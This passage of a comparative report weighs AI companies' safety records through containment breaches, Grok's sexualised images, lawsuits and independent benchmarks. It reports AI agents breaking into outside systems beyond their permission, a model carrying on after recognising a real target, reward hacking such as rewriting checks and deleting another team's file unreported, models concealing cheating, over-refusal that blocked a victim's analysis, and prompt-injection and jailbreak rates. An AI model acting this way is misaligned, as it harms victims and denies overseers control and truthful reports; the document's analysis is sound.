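A smaller OpenAI incident involved a much longer delay. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

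OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, and emailed the government on 10 September. It took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it, or 84 in total. (The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) date the access to 19 June, which would make it 83.)

OpenAI's email went to a general inbox and took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the company sent it, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It's unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met.

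The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, first called the incident unacceptable and later described the hack itself as minor. Both descriptions seem right, because the agent took little of value, but OpenAI knew for a month that the agent had broken into a government system and didn't tell the government. OpenAI came forward within two days when the victim had already gone public, but took 30 days when the victim hadn't noticed.

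Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI says it handled the next incident better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had reported another unauthorised access, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. He credited new real-time monitoring, which sets off an alarm if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way.

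### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious case, they got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious code that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems.

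Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Three days from discovery to notification is fast, and the two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic looks worse when the delay is measured from the incident rather than its discovery. The earliest incident, in April, went unreported for 88 to 117 days, depending on the exact date, longer than the Medicare access. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner.

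Anthropic also argues that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left internet access open, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation. This makes the incidents less alarming than a deliberate escape, but it doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. A comparison should judge severity by what happened rather than by how the company classifies it.

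The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that Meta later found its models had also hacked into companies from environments that should have been sealed off. Without the dates or the victims' identities, nobody can say whether Meta handled this better or worse than the other two companies. Google's entry remains unconfirmed.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that outside researchers also found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, but he calls this case less severe than an earlier one. If the agents really were OpenAI's, the case would count against the company's monitoring.

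### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's case is of a different kind, because it involved a product that the public was using and it harmed people directly. In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, and users began turning photographs of real people into sexual pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. It also estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. Over eleven days, that is an average of one image appearing to show a child every 41 seconds.

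xAI can't easily claim that nobody saw this coming. In August 2025, sixteen advocacy groups had asked American regulators to investigate Grok's "spicy" feature, which could generate nude videos, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*.

After a global backlash and temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reports. In mid-January it said it had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users warned that the people shown hadn't consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked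 images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", as Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) recalls. (The Mexico in that headline is New Mexico.)

Virginia and Oregon sued over the images on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico followed on 1 December. The courts have not yet tested their claims. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that limiting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia and Oregon both allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people. Oregon also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house, and that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information to act on.

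New Mexico alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of people in the state, including children. It also claims that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and that the company's leaders dismissed or ignored them, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026).

The company says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, that its filters now check both requests and results, and that it reports offenders to the police.

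If the claims about ignored warnings and a team of two or three are true, they will be the best evidence in any of these cases that a shortage of safety staff led to harm. The claims are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding that xAI showed no sign of a meaningful safety team. But the states' lawyers wrote the complaints to win their cases, and internal documents may complicate their account. Much of the case against xAI doesn't depend on the disputed claims, since the company marketed the feature and the pictures appeared in public.

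### Lawsuits over harm to minors

The established labs face similar suits. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children through ChatGPT and misleading parents about its safety. The states modeled their suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and others about protecting minors (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Miyares Puts Big Tech on Notice*, 2025). They said Meta had approved assistants that could "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". If this is accurate, Meta's approval was as deliberate a product decision as xAI's spicy mode, and Meta has a far larger research staff.

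OpenAI and Google also face wrongful-death suits. Death is the most serious harm on the list, but the claims remain allegations until a court decides whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths. That is much harder to establish than whether Grok made a certain picture.

### The incidents side by side

The table leaves out the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google because they cover many separate events. "Notice" means the day the company first told the victim or the public.

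| Company and incident | Severity | Who found it | Incident to notice | Discovery to notice | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July 2026 | Outside systems, limited private data | Hugging Face | 10 days | 2 days | Wider monitoring, stricter isolation, a training pause |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June 2026 | Outside system, no patient records found | OpenAI | 84 days | 30 days | Real-time monitoring of tests |
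| Anthropic: three organisations, from April 2026 | Outside systems, some real data | Anthropic | 88 to 117 days for the earliest | 3 days | Halted cyber evaluations, promised closer monitoring |
| Meta: escapes from testing, 2026 | Outside systems | Meta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Google | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI: Grok images, December 2025 to January 2026 | People, including apparent children | Users and researchers | None, as Grok posted them publicly | Does not apply | Limits on image tools, more filters |

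xAI's incident is clearly the most harmful of those with known details. It also has no disclosure delay, which isn't to the company's credit. A better measure of its response is the time it took to impose the main restrictions, about two and a half weeks from the start of the period that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, and those restrictions didn't fully work.

### What the companies gave up

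In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, where it remained on 26 August. Days after the Australian break-in became public in September, the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

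These pauses were real sacrifices for a company in a close race, but they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the Australian announcement. The pauses came when members of Congress were demanding explanations and proposing a law to require shutdown controls, so it's hard to tell how much they were due to OpenAI's own caution and how much to political pressure.

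An earlier decision at OpenAI may be better evidence of its ordinary habits. During limited internal use of a long-running model, the company saw failures that its standard tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored some access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It did this without prompting from a victim or regulator. However, OpenAI chose to publish this account, and did so one day before admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack.

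Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations and, according to the OECD entry, some of its training. Halting evaluations has a safety drawback, because the company then knows less about its next model's hacking ability. Stopping was still sensible because the tests themselves were causing the damage.

xAI's limits on image generation are the closest known equivalent among the newer entrants. They took a feature away from some users, but paying customers kept much of it, and xAI didn't withdraw the model. For DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba, the right entry is "unknown". Someone filling it in should look for postponed releases and suspended features, including in Chinese-language sources, and ask the companies directly. A company might also delay a model for safety reasons and never announce it. So on costly responses the evidence favours OpenAI and Anthropic over xAI, and it doesn't yet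 support a claim about newer entrants in general.

### Why known incidents are a biased sample

Outsiders learn about a containment incident only if the model is capable enough to break into something, the company gives it the chance, somebody notices, and somebody goes public. AI companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out.

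A simple count of publicly known incidents can make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. For example, two companies might each have ten incidents in a year. The first has good monitoring and usually publishes what it finds, so the public hears about eight. The second barely monitors its models, and the public hears about one. The first company then looks eight times as dangerous, although both had the same number of incidents.

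Between 22 and 30 July, the number of publicly known break-ins by Anthropic's models rose from zero to three. The count rose because Anthropic had reviewed its logs, not because the models had become more dangerous, and it might not have done so if OpenAI hadn't come forward. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later told Australia's parliament that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A company that doesn't keep or search such records couldn't meaningfully say whether similar cases had occurred.

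The lack of known containment incidents at DeepSeek is very weak evidence that DeepSeek is safe. Its models may not be capable enough for this kind of break-in. They may also have done it without anyone noticing, or DeepSeek may have noticed and not disclosed it. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, much of what they do happens where the company has no logs.

This bias probably makes the established labs look worse than they are compared with DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. It doesn't help xAI much, because Grok posted its images on a public social network where anybody could count them. If customers and journalists punish whichever company reports the most incidents, the easiest way for a company to look safer is to stop looking for them.

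Mandatory reporting would help, though it wouldn't reveal incidents that a company fails to detect. Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, including a duty to report incidents within a set time. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

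### Choosing a denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would need a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change which company looks worse. Recent state lawsuits, for example, number eight against OpenAI in October and three against xAI in November and December, so OpenAI looks worse on the raw count.

One option is to divide the number of lawsuits by the number of flagship releases in 2026. Each company had four, counting GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, and Grok 4.20, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 for xAI. OpenAI had two lawsuits per release and xAI had 0.75, so OpenAI still looks worse.

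OpenAI faces more suits than xAI, eight to three, but xAI probably faces more per user. If ChatGPT hypothetically had 800 million users and Grok had 60 million, OpenAI would face one suit per 100 million users and xAI would face five. xAI has the higher rate as long as ChatGPT has more than about 2.7 times as many users as Grok (eight divided by three), which it almost certainly does.

Harm to the public is better measured per user, since more users mean more chances for something to go wrong. That makes no sense for containment incidents, which happen in testing and training before customers are involved. These are better measured per test run, and Anthropic is unusual in having published its number of runs. Six of its 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Even if OpenAI published its total, it wouldn't be obvious what to count as one incident, because its Hugging Face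 incident involved many agents working together across separate runs.

A rate can also mislead if its numerator and denominator don't match. In a test by the UK's AISI, models with internet access took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to TechLetters' *AI agents coordinate*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If each model had 61 runs, Mythos 5 averaged 0.28 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.03. GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher rate only if Mythos 5 had at least 110 of the 122 runs, which seems unlikely. But all 19 actions came from ten runs, so a single run with many actions could account for much of the difference.

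## Testing the models directly

Incident rates are hard to compare partly because companies give their models different work, and few publish how much. Outside testers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks and counting the failures. They rarely need a company's permission, since they can buy access to Claude or Grok like any other customer and download open-weight models for free. Mistral could ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey, but it can't easily stop people from testing its models.

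Direct tests are probably the best evidence of how the models behave, though they reveal little about the rest of a company's conduct. They also miss models that a company keeps for itself or a few partners, which may be its most dangerous.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For instance, an AI agent told to make a program pass its checks might rewrite the checks instead of fixing the program. Developers train models by rewarding success, so a model can learn to take shortcuts that earn the same reward as doing the work. Reward hacking can also do damage outside a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer.

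The newest results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its findings with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, for the reward-hacking benchmark, Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

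OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and either Claude model. Faisal also gives a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which is too wide to support calling OpenAI's model five times as honest as Anthropic's. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is almost 47 points, far more than a single scenario or the uncertainty in Opus 5.5's score could explain.

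Google's position depends on which model one picks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7, but the later Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. Anthropic's rate also varied between versions, from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. A fair comparison of companies should therefore use models sold for similar purposes and released at about the same time. Google's newest models look much safer than xAI's on this test, though less safe than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

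A second test gives much higher rates for almost every model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work, from mathematical proofs to board games. In most categories, the researchers made it clear that they expected honest work and left a clue pointing to something like an answer key. They counted it as cheating if the agent went after the key, but not if it only noticed the clue. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager assessing its ability. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step.

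The table gives the results of both tests by company.

| Company | Gray Swan | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | 47% (GPT-6 Astra), 72% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) | 11% (Opus 5.5), 46% (Fable 5.1) |
| Google | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | Not confirmed | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
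| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | Not confirmed | 75% |
| Z.ai | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | Not tested |

The DeepSeek entry is unnamed in the researchers' table, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* identifies it. Z.ai's range is the one Faisal gives for the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test.

Only Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 appear in both columns. Opus 5.5 did far better than the other two on both tests, and the result is more credible because different organisations wrote them. The OpenAI figures are harder to reconcile because they are for different versions, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have reduced cheating a great deal between the two, or its models may do worse when the rules are only implied.

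If only each company's best model in the second test is counted, the four established labs average 43 percent, and xAI and DeepSeek average about 77. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but Anthropic's two models are 35 points apart, slightly more than the two groups are, and Google is level with DeepSeek.

Some odd results also don't show up in the overall scores. In the knowledge-work category, where agents prepared documents for clients, Fable 5.1 cheated in every episode and Grok 4.7 in 55 percent. In software engineering, Grok cheated on 15 percent of tasks, Muse Spark on 50 percent and DeepSeek's model on 68 percent. A company choosing a coding agent would learn more from the software engineering score than from the average of all ten categories.

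Part of the difference between the two tests probably comes from how they define cheating. Phan and colleagues mostly leave the rules implied because, they argue, an interviewer doesn't have to list every forbidden act. They found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and one reminder made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. One could object that an assistant who reads every useful file in the folder is often doing what the boss wants. The researchers' own work on chess gives this objection some support. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of another team's prompt so that agents had to show their chess ability against other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms.

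The UK's AISI defines cheating more strictly, as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach a goal. In July 2026 it tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview came from the two companies that had the best results on Gray Swan's test a few months later.

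### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides hostile instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, a web page, a document or a piece of code. For example, a criminal could send such an email to someone whose AI agent manages their inbox. If the attack works, the agent might send the criminal a private file while the user believes it is tidying the inbox. Prompt injection requires an attacker, unlike reward hacking, in which the agent itself misbehaves.

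Gray Swan's attacks succeeded least often against Google's models, in 2.3 percent of cases for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The Claude models' rates were slightly higher. The attacks succeeded most often against two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 percent and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3 percent.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, explains that these figures give the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Some reports, including Fakti.bg's, call them attack success rates, which makes them sound like the chance that a single attack works. If every attack independently had the same chance *p* of working, the figure would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. The reported figures would then imply a *p* of about 0.16 percent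 for Gemini 4 Argon, 6.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 17 percent for Nemotron. An attacker who can try 15 times will probably get through Kimi's defences, even though any one attempt will probably fail.

The formula is only approximate, because some attacks are much better than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, for an older model on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack worked 4.7 percent of the time and at least one of 100 worked 63 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99 percent. Two published rates are directly comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts.

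The headline claim of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) is that open models fare worst. That is true for prompt injection but not for reward hacking, where the two worst models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed. Google's results are the clearest argument against a single ranking, because Google has the worst model on one test and two different models that did best on the other. A buyer who looked at only one of the tests could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the company.

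The Moonshot and Nvidia results suggest that some open-weight models are easy to hijack. Neither company is among the nine compared here, though, so these results can't be used to judge models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral or Alibaba.

### Requests for dangerous help

A third group of tests covers how models respond to users with bad intentions. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI used the same method to try to get past the safeguards of four leading models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found reusable ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, despite spending more than a hundred times what its first success on Grok had cost.

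FAR.AI used only basic attacks and describes its standard as a minimum. The clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol may partly reflect AISI's testing before the model's release and doesn't show that a more skilled attacker would fail.

Among the four companies tested, the results fit a division between OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and Google and xAI on the other, rather than one between established labs and newer entrants. Google's model failed alongside xAI's, even though Google has one of the oldest and largest research groups in the industry.

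Google's results on Gray Swan's newer tests of chemical and biological misuse are better than those from earlier tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones, compared with 1.4 and 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google may have strengthened its safeguards since the earlier tests, but a different organisation ran those and used different methods, so the results don't prove it. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found these protections weaker under sustained pressure.

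A low failure rate per attempt can still add up to many failures. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest, at 11.4 percent.

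A model that refuses everything would do very well on such tests but would be useless. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, giving refusals more weight.

A combined score can hide the figure a reader most needs. If refusals count twice as much as answers, a model that refuses 96 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones would score about 87. A model that refuses 85 percent and answers 95 percent would score about 88, although it lets through almost four times as many harmful requests. A school might prefer the first model and a chemistry department the second, so both should look at the two percentages separately.

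Unnecessary refusals can also make people less safe. Axios reports that Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to analyse the July attack but ran into their guardrails. The company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. A test that only counted refusals would have scored these in the American models' favour, even though Hugging Face was the victim of the attack.

Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children. It left out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response. This makes the scores easier to defend, but they cover less, and a good score wouldn't show that a model resists prompt injection or does its work honestly.

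### How the set-up changes the score

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services, with whatever filters the company has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This comparison is realistic for someone planning an attack, because an attacker can choose to leave out the filters only when using an open-weight model.

Testing models as released is a less fair way to judge how carefully the companies trained them. Suppose two models are each trained to refuse harmful requests and do so 80 percent of the time. One company sells access and adds a filter that catches three quarters of the remaining requests, so its model scores 95 percent. The other releases its model for download and scores 80 percent. The whole difference comes from the filter, but a reader might easily attribute it to worse training. The second company may even use an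 equally good filter in its own app, which the test doesn't cover.

Testing the bare model is still useful because a business that runs an open-weight model itself gets only the protection built into the model. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said of businesses that host such models for their employees, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." For a business that buys the model through a supplier with its own filters, the relevant test is of the whole service. Whether it is unsafe to release a model openly is a separate question.

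The length of the conversation also matters. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 closed models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. The table gives the success rates for some of these models, as reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

| Model | One message | Several messages |
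|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Not confirmed | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 does better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages but worse in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro was by far the weakest of these models on single messages, but did better than Gemini 3 Pro in longer conversations. Many familiar safety benchmarks use only single messages, including TrustLLM, which the Future of Life Institute relies on for part of its current harms grade. A company could do well on these benchmarks and still sell a model whose safeguards fail after a few more messages.

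The two rows for Grok matter most for comparing the groups, because one setting determines whether the newer company's model looks safer than the established lab's. Grok did worse than Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning off, which Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes as the default, but much better with reasoning on. Cisco found no mention of this kind of variation in any benchmark or model card it reviewed. In an earlier study, Cisco broke through Mistral Large 2's safeguards more than 90 percent of the time in longer conversations, but that model dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to Mistral's current models.

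Testers also have to decide whether to publish their questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders have to trust that the items are fair. The Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, so critics can inspect it, but companies can train their next models to pass it. A sudden improvement on a public test is therefore less convincing than the same improvement on a private one.

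### The evaluators' own interests

Independent testers still need money and access to models, and AI companies can supply both. Of the testers discussed here, Gray Swan has the closest known ties to AI companies. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, presumably including some whose models it also ranks publicly. Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, sits on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's models took the first four places on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test.

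Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped design a Gray Swan competition on prompt injection, along with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The resulting paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from all three companies but none from Google or xAI. Gray Swan also credits Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark in its changelog for 2 December.

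These ties don't show that Gray Swan favoured anyone. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has the final say over them, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Some of the results also don't favour the companies it works with. Google wasn't a partner in the competition but has the two best models on prompt injection, while Nvidia's Nemotron came last even though Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new safety tests.

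A subtler problem is that a company can get better at the tests of an organisation it works with. Participants in the competition made more than 272,000 attacks on thirteen models. A company that studies those attacks can train its next model to resist similar ones, which would be a real improvement but might not carry over to different kinds of attacks. Anthropic itself published the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, so at least one company already follows its performance on these benchmarks.

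Gray Swan's ties are a good reason to give little weight to the 3.3-point gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. They don't justify dismissing Grok's 50.9 percent, though, because the Center for AI Safety also found that Grok cheated far more often than Opus 5.5.

Other testers have interests of their own. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, are partners in the risk taxonomy behind the Artificial Analysis index, and the partners helped identify which harms it covers first. Gray Swan is also a partner, so the two December projects aren't completely separate. Cisco's study recommended that customers add protections outside the model. That advice is sensible given the study's results, but Cisco also has a commercial interest in it because it sells such protections. That interest is a reason to check the study's general conclusion that every model needs extra protection,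 though it gives Cisco no obvious motive for treating Grok more harshly than Claude.

Government testers don't depend on the companies for income, but they aren't neutral about everything. NIST notes that CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, worked with Gray Swan and several frontier labs on the competition. CAISI also evaluates DeepSeek's models, while the US government treats Chinese AI as a rival. Its results could still be accurate. A reader should check whether it tested the American models with their filters on and DeepSeek's without, and whether DeepSeek has replaced the model since.

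## Measuring research depth and regrouping the companies

The comparisons of ratings, release records, incidents and tests all use the same two groups. This grouping is based on a guess that the established labs have more experienced researchers and more people working on safety. Before attributing the gap in the grades to research depth, we should check whether that guess is right and whether the gap remains when the companies are grouped in other ways.

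### Safety staff

The most useful public estimate of safety staff dates from March 2026. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI wouldn't say how many people they had working on safety, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or under 3.4 percent. It put 119 of them at Anthropic, which leaves 254 at the other three companies, an average of about 85 each. The column doesn't give separate figures for those three.

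OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across its main teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people doing it. That may be true, but the count could also be too high in places, because Glass.ai included bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship for safety researchers, so some of the 119 may have left by now.

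In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name, purpose and approximate number of full-time technical staff of each technical safety team, with each person counted only once. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams, but only Z.ai gave a staff number. It reported more than ten people in a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. That's a small team, but it would be unfair to mark Z.ai down for giving a number when the larger companies didn't give one.

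The lowest figure, two or three people, comes from an allegation by Virginia and Oregon that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to that size. It covers only that team, not all of xAI's safety staff. IBTimes UK doesn't say when the cut happened or how big the team was before, so readers can't tell how many people it lost.

There is no comparable headcount for Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral or Alibaba. Alibaba divides its safety work between the Qwen team and the company's security team, which would make a count difficult. The number of experienced researchers of all kinds is even harder to find. Google DeepMind employs about 4,000 people, but many of them aren't researchers.

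Headcounts also don't measure what researchers achieve. Olson points out that a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. She sees this as a sign that companies get a lot of good publicity from small investments. These examples also suggest that a small team can matter a great deal if the company gives it enough resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its new Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control future AI systems, but disbanded it within a year. A good comparison would include the share of each company's computing power that goes to safety researchers, as well as their number.

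### Safety papers

Publications are easier to count than staff. The Future of Life Institute uses a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, and has extended it to the end of May 2026. The collection covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. It excludes model cards, work on hallucinations and research aimed at making models more capable.

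| Company | Safety staff | Papers, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 (disputed estimate) | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | No separate figure | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | No figure | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No figure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
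| xAI | 2 or 3 testing safeguards (alleged) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No figure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No figure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

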